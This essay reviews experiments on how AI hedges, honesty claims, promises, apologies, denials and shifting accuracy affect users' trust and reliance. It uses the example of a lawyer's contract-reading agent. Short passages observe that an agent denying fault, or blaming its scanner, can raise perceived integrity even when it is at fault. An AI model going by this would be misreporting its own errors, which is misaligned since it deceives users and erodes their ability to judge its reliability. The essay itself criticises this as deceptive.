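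A lawyer may doubt the agent's date but use it anyway because the deadline is close. Another may check the scan, misread the handwriting as the agent did, and trust the date more. A third may reject the date without checking. A study that measured only reliance would not distinguish the first two lawyers, although only the second checked the date. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured scepticism or verification directly.

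In Kim and colleagues' study, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one, a significant difference. The increase with impersonal hedges, from 19% to 27%, was not significant. Participants without AI searched the web for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for those who saw unhedged AI answers, so the hedges restored only a small part of the searching that the AI had replaced.

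Participants may have overstated how often they checked sources. Across the three groups with AI, they said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

Villavicencio and colleagues logged clicks and searches, and found that uncertainty information could reduce checking. Participants who saw a score for each step of the argument searched the web less and clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. Participants who saw scores did direct their searches better, searching about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. But they were neither more accurate nor faster than people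 without scores, and they agreed with just as many wrong answers.

Checking often failed, too. One participant reported carefully checking information through web searches and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions right, the score expected from guessing since each question had two possible answers.

Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that cues such as "I'm not sure..." motivate users to verify an agent's output. They studied verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and found positive effects on user experience. People who checked an answer through the agent's own explanations reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked its information sources, but found the process more seamless.

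It isn't obvious which of these groups was better off. Reading the explanation is convenient because the user stays in the conversation, but the explanation comes from the same agent whose answer is in doubt. A weak explanation could expose an error, or it could make the user doubt a correct answer. An outside source can independently confirm a correct answer, which would justify more trust. If users chose how to check, those who already distrusted the agent may have preferred one method.

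Blanchard and colleagues review a later experiment by Kim and others in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues infer that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations may only make an answer feel complete. They report the weakest and most mixed results for general notices that a chatbot can make mistakes.

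In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, 400 people worked on logic problems and numerical estimates. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied its answer without stating it each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they should not have, or after not relying on it when they should have.

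### What users infer from words, numbers and length

A language model may have useful information about its own accuracy that its wording does not convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with participants' estimates of the probability that the models' answers were right. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw only the answer and an explanation.

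Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The three models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

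In a second set of experiments, explanations began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' estimates rose with each step in expressed confidence. They also rose with the length of the explanation, even though longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation may therefore weaken the effect of a hedge. Li and colleagues found that learners detected more of the logical errors when the tutor's answers were shorter.

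Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the cases in which a model's explanation sounded as confident as the model was. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better than in the first experiments.

But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The questions were hard, and participants followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge can improve a decision only if the user knows something that the chatbot doesn't, can look up the answer, or can put off the decision.

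Users also disagree about what a chatbot's stated confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about possible designs for a chatbot's confidence display. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. This interpretation is risky because the confidence is only a prediction of what a check would find. Several participants switched between meanings during the interview.

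Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 US users of generative AI. Each person saw one exchange about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, in which the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. Most people also saw an indication of confidence, given as a label (high or low), a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording about whether sources agreed. The level of confidence shown did not depend on whether the answer was right.

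People rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). The effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers. The format of the confidence statement mattered little, though percentages produced the lowest trust, significantly lower than labels. Most of the people interviewed had preferred percentages because they were exact. The comparison between percentages and labels is hard to interpret because "85%" may sound less certain than "high".

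After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust rose by about 0.5 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 if it was wrong. Confident errors reduced trust more than hedged ones, but a smaller fall does not by itself mean that trust ended higher. The experiment covered only one answer and did not ask participants to act on it.

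Standard phrases could reduce some of the ambiguity in how chatbots express uncertainty. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people interpret five expressions, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", consistently enough for medicine and intelligence analysis to use them as a scale. "I'm not sure", which is not one of the five, could mean a 40% or a 90% chance of being right, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to spend ten minutes checking the answer.

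Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated advice from a language model. Advice that expressed a medium level of uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than advice that expressed a high or low level. This held regardless of how accurate the advice was, so part of the benefit may come from a tone that people find easy to work with, rather than from information about when the advice is wrong.

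### Hiding doubtful content

A chatbot could leave out the doubtful parts of an answer instead of flagging them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 employees of their company, IBM. Participants read biographies written by ChatGPT, in which human reviewers had found 43% of the factual claims to be wrong. Depending on their group, participants saw:

- the original text;
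- the text with false claims highlighted in orange;
- the text with true claims highlighted in blue;
- the text with false claims removed and marked "[..]";
- the text with false claims made vague, such as "another country" in place of "Paris".

Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could consult Wikipedia. The proportion who judged correctly was 90% with vague wording, 86% with removal, 78% with either the original text or blue highlighting, and 66% with orange highlighting. The only significant differences were between orange highlighting and the two methods that hid false claims, vague wording and removal. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy with those two methods than with any of the others.

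Orange highlighting did surprisingly badly, even though it marked the false claims as accurately as a human reviewer. Perhaps some readers took the colour for emphasis, as in a textbook. Readers of the highlighted text also opened Wikipedia less often than readers of the original text (37% against 58%), but that difference was not significant.

The higher trust in the edited biographies was partly deserved, because they contained fewer errors. The experiment therefore compared worse and better texts more than it compared two ways to express doubt. The test may also have favoured the edited biographies, because its statements came from the originals. Readers of an edited version could suspect a false statement simply because it was missing from their text.

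No human reviewers check a chatbot's replies for errors before users see them, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Flagging uncertain answers instead of discarding them would let users see and check them. If the lawyer's agent is unsure of a correct expiry date because the handwriting was hard to read, showing the date with a hedge lets the lawyer compare it with the scan instead of having to find it from scratch.

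## Experiments on perceived integrity and on promises to do better

If admitting a weakness is evidence of honesty, an agent that does so should gain in perceived integrity, even if it loses in perceived ability. A promise to do better can also affect how honest an agent seems, because the agent is predicting that it will make fewer mistakes, and users can compare that prediction with what it does next.

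### An agent that says it values honesty

In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories in 15 meals with the help of an AI assistant. In each round, participants saw a picture of a dish and picked one of four calorie counts. They then saw the assistant's pick and an explanation of it. They ticked a box if they thought the assistant could estimate the calories better than they could, and chose whether to submit its answer or their own. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten. After learning the correct answer, participants could adjust a "trust meter" that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50.

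The assistant was right in 11 of the 15 rounds and made its four errors in the same rounds for everyone. Only the explanations differed between the four groups of 40:

- The baseline explanation gave the source of the data, the estimated total and the assistant's answer.
- The honesty explanation began "I think it is important to be honest" and went on to admit that the assistant was not entirely sure of the total. In the printed example, it pointed out an item on the plate that the assistant could not identify, blamed limited training data, and put overall confidence at 62.5%.
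- The transparency explanation began with the importance of being transparent, and described how the assistant had reached its answer by finding a similar dish.
- The fairness explanation began with the importance of being fair and unbiased, and described possible bias. In one example, the people who had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry were all from Western countries, and none was listed as a chef.

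The honesty explanation is a declaration of principle followed by an accuracy forecast. But the transparency and fairness explanations also expressed doubt, and the printed examples of all three give the same 62.5% confidence. The experiment therefore mainly compares ways of expressing uncertainty.

### A formal definition of appropriate trust

Mehrotra and colleagues define appropriate trust for tasks that a person must either do alone or leave to the agent. Let T be the person's trust in the agent for the task, and B the person's belief about their own trustworthiness. Let W(agent) and W(human) be how trustworthy each really is, meaning how well each performs the task. Trust is appropriate in two cases:

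- T > B, W(agent) ≥ W(human), and the person chooses the agent;
- T < B, W(human) ≥ W(agent), and the person chooses to do the task.

In other words, the person must correctly judge who is better and act on that judgment. People overtrust the agent when they trust and choose it but would have done better themselves, and undertrust it when they trust and choose themselves but the agent would have done better. In the remaining cases, people choose the party they trust less, which Mehrotra and colleagues call inconsistency. An inconsistent choice can still turn out well. For example, one participant thought the agent was better at identifying a dish but chose their own answer because the agent had been wrong about a similar one.

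In the experiment, a ticked box meant T > B, and the participant or the assistant counted as more trustworthy on a dish if their number was closer to the correct calorie count. For example, if the correct count was 97 calories, a participant who picked 66 was more trustworthy on that dish than an assistant that picked 143.

This definition is stricter than appropriate reliance, which depends only on what people do. Like other outcome-based measures, it also depends partly on luck.

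### Where trust and good choices came apart

The table shows how often each result occurred.

| Share of rounds | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Inconsistency with a good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Inconsistency with a bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Undertrust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
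| Overtrust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

Fairness explanations significantly increased appropriate trust, while honesty explanations made almost no difference (p = .60). None of the explanations significantly affected overtrust or undertrust.

The benefit of the fairness explanations looks much smaller if we count only participants' final choices. Adding the first two rows gives the share of rounds in which participants chose an answer at least as close as the alternative. This was 74.5% in the baseline group, 71.8% with honesty, 71.2% with transparency and 77.0% with fairness. Fairness explanations raised appropriate trust by 13.4 percentage points but raised the share of these choices by only 2.5. Most of the gain in appropriate trust came from participants' stated opinions matching their choices more often.

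The tick box may explain part of this. Leaving it empty counted as trusting oneself more, so a participant who chose the assistant but didn't tick the box counted as inconsistent. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the fairness explanations worked by increasing trust, which would also lead people to tick the box more often. An admission of possible bias seems to have reassured one participant, who reasoned that if the assistant reported a biased dataset, this must be true, and found the assistant "more trustworthy than my common sense".

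Honesty explanations raised scores on the trust meter. In Mehrotra and colleagues' statistical model, the honesty group's trust was 7.8 points above the baseline group's after wrong answers and 3.2 points above it after right ones. When the assistant made an error after a right answer, trust fell by about 14 points in the baseline group but only about 9 in the honesty group. The smaller drop matches the prediction that people react less to errors they have been prepared for.

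The assistant was equally accurate in every group, so this extra trust did not reflect a difference in ability. It also did not lead to better choices. Honesty explanations raised people's trust without making it more appropriate. Fairness explanations did make trust more appropriate, although trust-meter scores did not rise significantly.

Mehrotra and colleagues also write that honesty explanations produced more trust than the other kinds, but their model compares each kind only with the baseline. The gap between honesty and fairness explanations was 3.8 points, with a standard error of roughly 3, so it could easily be due to chance.

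Participants never rated the assistant's integrity, so it is unknown whether the honesty explanations made it seem honest. Three people in a pilot study correctly matched the explanations to the principles they were meant to express, but they could have recognised a claim to honesty without believing it. The best evidence that anyone believed it is a comment from one participant in the honesty group: "based on all rounds—I think it is, so I trust it". This person seems to have compared the assistant's words with its results, as the honesty account predicts.

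A dishonest agent could just as easily say that it values honesty, so the declaration is weak evidence. A more direct test would give two groups the same confidence information, show the declaration to only one group, and ask both to rate the agent's integrity before and after its errors.

### Failures that look like choices

Perceived integrity may also depend on why users think an agent failed. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, studied this with 44 students who each carried out two military missions in a computer game. A partner, a virtual soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the others, guided them around hidden explosives. Partway through each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead.

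The partner then explained its advice as an error in one mission and as a choice in the other. For the error, it said "I failed to advise you correctly" and explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. For the choice, it said it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the partner had exposed the student to danger. Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity after an early success, after the explosion, and after the explanation.

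| Belief (1 to 5) | Explanation | After early success | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Describing the failure as an error significantly improved perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and the last two returned almost to their original levels. Describing it as a choice improved perceived ability, left perceived integrity about the same, and lowered perceived benevolence further. With either explanation, perceived ability stayed well below its original level. Ratings did not differ measurably between the human and robot partners.

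Kox and colleagues had expected an admission of error to do little to improve perceived ability. They suggest that it worked partly as an apology, and that some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. This happened even with the robot, although the sensor was part of it. A chatbot that blames its document scanner for a wrong date might benefit in the same way, whether or not the scanner is at fault.

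Every group received an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from continuing the mission without another explosion. This wouldn't account for the difference between the two explanations, because every student heard both, in varying order. The explanation had no significant effect on whether students would take the partner on another mission, so changes in perceived integrity and benevolence did not clearly affect reliance.

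These results suggest a risk for an agent that forecasts a failure and then goes ahead. Suppose the lawyer's agent says it will be less accurate on scanned contracts, but still enters their expiry dates in the firm's calendar. One date is wrong and a lease lapses. The lawyer would probably have seen this as an error if there had been no warning, but now knows that the agent expected more errors and went ahead anyway, much like the partner that chose the quick route. The accurate forecast could make the lawyer more confident that the agent tells the truth, but also make them doubt that it was looking after the firm's interests.

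The partner in Kox and colleagues' experiment revealed the risk only after the explosion. A warning beforehand lets the user stop the agent, check its work or accept the risk. Correct warnings seemed to raise trust in Alhaji and colleagues' experiment with car batteries, where a robot that had announced "I cannot" went ahead only when the participant told it to.

Waiting for permission may therefore matter as much as giving a warning, but neither experiment varied the two separately. Doing so would take at least three groups: one whose agent says nothing, one whose agent warns and carries on, and one whose agent warns and waits for an answer.

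### Promises of improvement

A promise to do better is a claim about the future made after a failure. Kox's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, distinguishes preventative strategies, such as stating uncertainty before a failure, from reactive ones, such as apologising afterwards. It lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer to repair the damage, a request for forgiveness and a promise that the failure will not happen again. Because an apology can combine several of these, experiments need to separate the effect of the promise from that of the other parts.

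The general evidence on trust repair is inconsistent. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a review in which Esterwood and Robert found no consistent pattern in the effects of trust repair across human-robot experiments.

In *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, Esterwood, Ali and colleagues (2023) tested a promise made without an apology or explanation. Their 20 participants sat in a driving simulator, watched over two self-driving ground vehicles and played a simple game for bonus pay. The vehicles were supposed to ask for help when they met an obstacle. Each vehicle once stopped for no reason and failed to ask. It then told half of the participants, "I promise I'll ask for help when I need it next time", and said nothing to the others.

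At the end, participants who had heard the promises rated the vehicles 1.37 points higher on benevolence, a significant difference. Perceived ability, integrity and overall trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the groups, though trustworthiness came close (p = .059). With only ten people in each group, the lack of a significant effect on integrity is only weak evidence that the promises had no effect on it. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.33 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86 to 1.52.

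The content of the promise may explain why perceived benevolence rose but perceived ability did not. Each vehicle promised to give people specific warnings when it needed help, which concerns its conduct towards the user. It did not promise to make fewer driving errors.

The design also never had a vehicle repeat its mistake, so the experiment shows only how people respond to unbroken promises.

### Empty and broken promises

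An agent can promise to do better even if nothing about it has changed. Albayram, Jensen and colleagues (2020) studied such promises in *Investigating the Effects of (Empty) Promises on Human-Automation Interaction and Trust Repair*. According to a later summary of their results, people found optimistic promises, such as "I promise to do better", the least believable kind. This is reasonable, because the statement doesn't explain the failure or give any reason to expect a change.

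*Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports an online study of a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its body language. The robot apologised, and some versions of the apology included a promise or a warning. Participants trusted the robot significantly less when it made a promise and then broke it than when it gave a general apology.

Both the promise and the general apology accompanied repeated failures, so the failures alone cannot explain the loss of trust. People seem to have also trusted the robot less because its promise proved false. This may be sensible, since they had learned that its statements about itself were unreliable. But lower trust does not necessarily mean that they judged the robot's ability less accurately or accepted less of its good advice.

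Nesset and colleagues' study is unusual in including both a promise to do better and a warning about future errors, but the result they emphasise concerns the promise. Comparing a broken promise with a general apology cannot show whether adding a warning to the apology would have protected trust. Testing that would require comparing the apology with and without the warning, and measuring what people did when the robot's next message was correct.

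How people interpret a broken promise may depend on whether they blame incompetence or dishonesty. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), a robot broke a promise during a competitive game, presented the breach as a failure of either competence or integrity, and then either apologised or denied responsibility. According to Kox's summary, apologising worked best after a failure of competence, and denial worked best after a failure of integrity. Kox and colleagues report that other experiments have found the opposite.

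Denial does not restore trust consistently, and its success would be worrying even if it did, because a denial can work by persuading users that the agent did nothing wrong when it was at fault. Users would then see the agent as having more integrity because it deceived them, so a rise in perceived integrity does not by itself show that a repair has made trust more accurate.

Repeated mistakes may damage trust in a way that no statement can fully repair. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes a study in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully repair trust after three mistakes. A promise of improvement loses credibility with each new mistake, but broken promises are only part of the problem, because an apology that makes no claim about the future also failed to restore trust completely.

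### Promises compared with announced updates

An agent can give users a reason to expect improvement by announcing that its developers have updated its model. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared such an announcement with a promise, an apology and a denial. Their 300 participants judged whether a simulated AI had correctly named what was in a picture. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were easy to judge, such as a circle or a cat, while others showed shapes invented for the study or obscure animals such as a markhor.

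Participants saw 30 pictures in three blocks of ten. The AI's accuracy was set at 80% in the first block, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Before the third block, four groups read a message from the AI and a fifth read nothing. In each message, the AI acknowledged that trust had fallen and ended by saying it hoped participants could trust it again.

Pareek and colleagues measured trust with a seven-point questionnaire after each block. It fell by about 0.7 points between the first and second blocks. The differences they report between groups after the third block imply the following effects:

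| Message | Difference in trust from no message, shapes | Difference in trust from no message, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Announced update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The announced update raised trust significantly more than no message, a promise or a denial. The apology did significantly better only than the denial, so the evidence that it works better than no message is weaker than Pareek and colleagues' discussion suggests. In an earlier experiment in Kox's thesis, with 66 people and a robot that failed to detect an enemy, expressing regret was crucial to repairing trust, and adding an explanation helped further.

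The promise had almost no effect on trust, even though the AI kept it by improving from 20% to 80% accuracy. The group that read no message saw the same improvement, so people may have given the AI credit for getting better but not for predicting it. This counts against the idea that accurate forecasts increase trust, at least for a single vague forecast of improvement.

Participants' comments suggest why they discounted the promise. One said it was not authentic because it came from a machine, and another "assumed it was doing its best already". Others saw the promise as a sign that the AI was learning, which helped them trust it. People who read about an update could imagine that somebody had fixed a faulty model. One became less suspicious that the AI was giving wrong answers on purpose, which suggests that the update message may have affected perceived integrity or benevolence, but Pareek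 and colleagues did not measure either separately.

To make the update seem authentic, the researchers also added a six-second delay before the third block, which they did not do for the other messages. The delay may have made the improvement more believable, so the wording may not account for the whole effect.

After the announced update, trust rose above its level in the first block, although the AI's accuracy had only returned to its original 80%, so at least one of these two levels of trust did not match its accuracy. Without a message, trust stayed below its original level, which could have been too cautious or closer to the truth. A trust questionnaire cannot show whether the group with more trust was better calibrated.

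The comparison also doesn't show whether the update helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether participants agreed with the AI on each picture, but they compared the messages using the trust questionnaire. Across all groups, participants correctly judged whether the AI was right on only about half of the unfamiliar pictures, no better than chance.

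Participants didn't know enough to judge the unfamiliar pictures themselves, so they were more likely to accept the AI's answer on one if it had just been right about a familiar picture. This rule is useful when the AI's accuracy on the two kinds of picture rises and falls together, as it did in the experiment. But if an update to the lawyer's agent improved only its reading of typed contracts, a lawyer who used the same rule would wrongly expect better results on handwriting. Announcing which kind of work had improved would reduce this risk, just as a specific warning can limit a loss of trust to the work it concerns.

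### Broken promises and needless warnings

A broken promise to do better encourages users to rely on an agent that still makes mistakes, while a needless warning leads them to check or take over work that the agent would have done correctly.

Whether a false promise does more harm than a needless warning depends on how much harm an undetected error does. Suppose the lawyer has 20 scans, and that checking one takes ten minutes and always reveals any error. After a needless warning, the lawyer checks all 20, finds nothing and loses 200 minutes. After a false promise, the lawyer checks none and misses four wrong dates. If each wrong date takes 100 minutes to put right, the lawyer spends 400 minutes on corrections but saved 200 by not checking, so the net loss is also 200 minutes. If a wrong date does more harm than that, as one that caused a lease to lapse surely would, the false promise is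 worse.

The effect on trust is harder to compare, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | What the agent expressed | Beliefs or trust measured | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Honesty, transparency or fairness | Trust meter; no rating of integrity | Choice between own answer and the agent's |
| Kox and colleagues | An error or a choice | Ability, benevolence and integrity | None, but students rated their willingness to use the partner again |
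| Esterwood and colleagues | A promise to ask for help | Ability, benevolence and integrity | None reported for the promise |
| Nesset and colleagues | An apology, sometimes with a promise or warning | Trust in general | None reported |
| Pareek and colleagues | A promise, update, apology or denial | Trust in general | Agreement with the AI, but not compared between messages |

Only Kox et al. and Esterwood et al. measured perceived integrity separately, and neither tested a broken promise or a needless warning. Nesset et al. found lower trust after a broken promise, but participants may have thought the robot had less integrity or may have believed it was unable to improve.

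Alhaji and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison between needless warnings and false assurances. When the robot succeeded, trust was 1.1 points lower if it had announced "I cannot" than if it had announced "I can". When it failed, trust was 0.7 points lower if it had announced "I can" than if it had given a correct warning. Needless warnings therefore reduced trust at least as much as false assurances did. But "I can" only predicted how the robot would do on the next screw, and people may hold a broken promise to do better after a failure against an agent more strongly than a wrong prediction.

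Users may also fail to notice a broken promise, just as they may never learn that a warning was unnecessary. For example, a lawyer who stops checking an agent's work after it promises to do better may miss its later errors. The failures in these experiments were much easier to notice, so a broken promise may take longer to affect trust in ordinary work.

Users can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an agent broke a promise it kept. Suppose an agent promises to do better and its error rate falls from 20% to 10%. It still has a 65% chance of making at least one error in its next ten tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 89% if it had not improved. A user who treats any further error as a broken promise will therefore usually misjudge the agent within those ten tasks.

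A promise about conduct is easier to keep and to check than a promise of accuracy. The lawyer's agent cannot guarantee that every date will be right, but it can promise to read the amendments before the main text every time. The vehicles' promise to ask for help was also about conduct, but a vehicle that keeps it by asking whenever it has the slightest doubt will produce many needless warnings.

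## Experiments in which accuracy changes during use

Users can also learn how accurate an agent is from its results. A lawyer who keeps finding wrong dates in the scanned contracts will start checking them whether or not the agent gave a warning. How much a warning adds depends on how soon users notice a decline themselves and whether they then change their behavior. Most experiments on general warnings kept the AI's accuracy steady, so they can't show how much a warning adds when accuracy falls.

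### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a general warning on users of an AI whose accuracy fell and then recovered. They ran four small experiments with 131 participants in total, one for each combination of two tasks and two settings (laboratory and online). Each participant did one task. In the first task, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types using rules about colour, proportions and curvature. In the second, they distinguished real photographs of faces and objects from AI-generated ones. Everyone first classified 216 images alone, then classified them in a second session with advice from a simulated AI.

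The advice had a 90% chance of being right on the first 72 images. Over the next 72, this chance fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%. It returned to 90% for the last 72. Peters and Scharlau mention feedback only for the practice trials.

One group read that the AI was very good at the task, that it might still make some errors, and that they should use its classifications. The other group also read that the AI's errors can be very obvious to humans, that intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Since both groups knew that the AI could err, the experiment compares a strong general warning with a mild one. Neither group was told that the advice would get worse.

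In this study, d′ measures how well participants told the two kinds of image apart, not how well they told right advice from wrong. Peters and Scharlau calculated how much each person's d′ changed with advice, separately for images with right and wrong advice. Following all advice raises d′ a lot on images with right advice and lowers it a lot on images with wrong advice, whereas appropriate reliance raises d′ on the images with right advice without lowering it on the others.

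Average d′ rose from 0.95 without advice to 1.83 with it. For a person with no bias towards either category, this equals going from about 68% correct to 82%. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because participants had seen the images before, but both groups had the same practice.

The sceptical instruction did not help. Correct advice raised d′ by 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the other group, a small but probably real difference. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 and 0.68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At best, the instruction slightly reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. Only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version with shapes, showed a benefit.

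The numbers of decisions that Peters and Scharlau report give the same picture:

| | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Switched to right advice from a different first-session answer | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice from a different first-session answer | 34.3% | 34.8% |

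d′ measures how well each group told right advice from wrong. It is about 1.2 for both groups when calculated from the first two rows and between 1.0 and 1.1 for both when calculated from the last two.

The instruction may have failed because participants read it once, before they started. Peters and Scharlau cite a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on display reduced overreliance among language-model users.

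Constant scepticism also suited only the bad phase, which was a third of the task. Following every piece of advice would have given about 90% right answers in the good phases and 60% in the bad one. Participants' d′ values correspond to roughly 84% and 75% respectively. More caution could have helped them in the bad phase, but it would have reduced their right answers in the other two, and they couldn't tell from the instruction which phase they were in.

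### Trust after accuracy recovers

Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the second session. The first drop in accuracy, from 90% to 75%, did not measurably change the ratings. Peters and Scharlau report in their discussion that trust had fallen and distrust had risen by the end of the bad phase. When the advice improved again, participants' performance returned to its earlier level, but their trust did not measurably recover.

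The paper is inconsistent about whether trust rose or fell after the decline. The abstract reports a rise, which fits the signs in the regression results, but the discussion and conclusion report a fall. Peters also describes a fall in a summary by TRR 318, the research programme behind the study. A fall is the more plausible reading, but the result needs replication.

If trust did stay low, that may have been reasonable. An AI whose accuracy has dropped for 72 images could become less accurate again, and by the end its overall accuracy was about 80%, compared with 90% at the start. Participants also had only 72 images to regain trust.

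Distrust rose less in the group that had read the sceptical instruction, as the expectation-setting account predicts. But this was the only one of eight comparisons between the groups to show a clear difference, and the group whose distrust rose less did not make better decisions.

### Reliance without a change in trust

People may also rely on an aid differently without reporting any change in trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The split was always 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability changed in steps of ten percentage points, rising from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and falling from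 100% to 50% for the rest. Participants knew from the instructions that the aid was not always accurate, and they received no feedback.

When the aid disagreed with their first answer, participants whose aid was improving switched to its answer more often over time, and those whose aid was declining did so less often. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. In both groups, the switching rate changed by only two or three percentage points for each ten-point change in reliability. Trust ratings, which participants gave every ten images, did not change measurably in either group.

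This looks like learning without feedback, but the same pattern could appear if nobody learned anything. A perfect aid disagrees only with wrong first answers, which people are probably less sure of. An aid that is right half of the time also disagrees with many right ones. For example, a participant might be right 70% of the time alone, and switch to the aid's answer in 50% of disagreements when their first answer was wrong but only 40% when it was right. With a perfect aid, they would switch in 50% of all disagreements. With an aid that is right half of the time, 70% of disagreements would involve a right first answer, so they would switch in only 43%.

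Holland and Neyedli's follow-up, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), gave 80 people the true answer after every image. Their trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. Participants who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even though its accuracy eventually fell to chance. The reported statistics suggest that the analysis treated each person's six blocks of images as independent evidence, so this difference is less certain than it appears.

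Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, and Holland and Neyedli infer that people kept relying on it throughout. They are probably right, but the pattern doesn't show whether feedback changed how much people relied on the aid. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone and blindly accepts half of the aid's answers will get 85% right with a perfect aid and 60% with a random one, without changing how often they accept its answers.

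When quality falls suddenly, users have less time to adjust. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), 69.6% of participants' final moves were good in the ten trials before an AI's advice deteriorated. That share fell to 20.8% in the next five trials, then rose to 32.8% in the last five, recovering about a quarter of the drop. The choices participants made before seeing the AI's advice did not get measurably worse, so the drop came from the advice.

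### Gradual decline and the timing of errors

*Almost Human* (2016), by de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, reports three experiments in which advice from a computer, an avatar or a human became gradually less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike agents held up better, especially when there was more uncertainty, an effect the paper calls trust resilience. Giving the agents humanlike ways to repair trust largely removed the differences between them. Trust resilience was not necessarily an advantage, because the advice was getting worse and trust that held up could become less accurate with every round.

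The effect may not be dependable. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, repeated the design with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. Four agents (a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer) gave advice whose reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero. The decline in trust varied between agents, but there was little evidence that trust was resilient for any of them.

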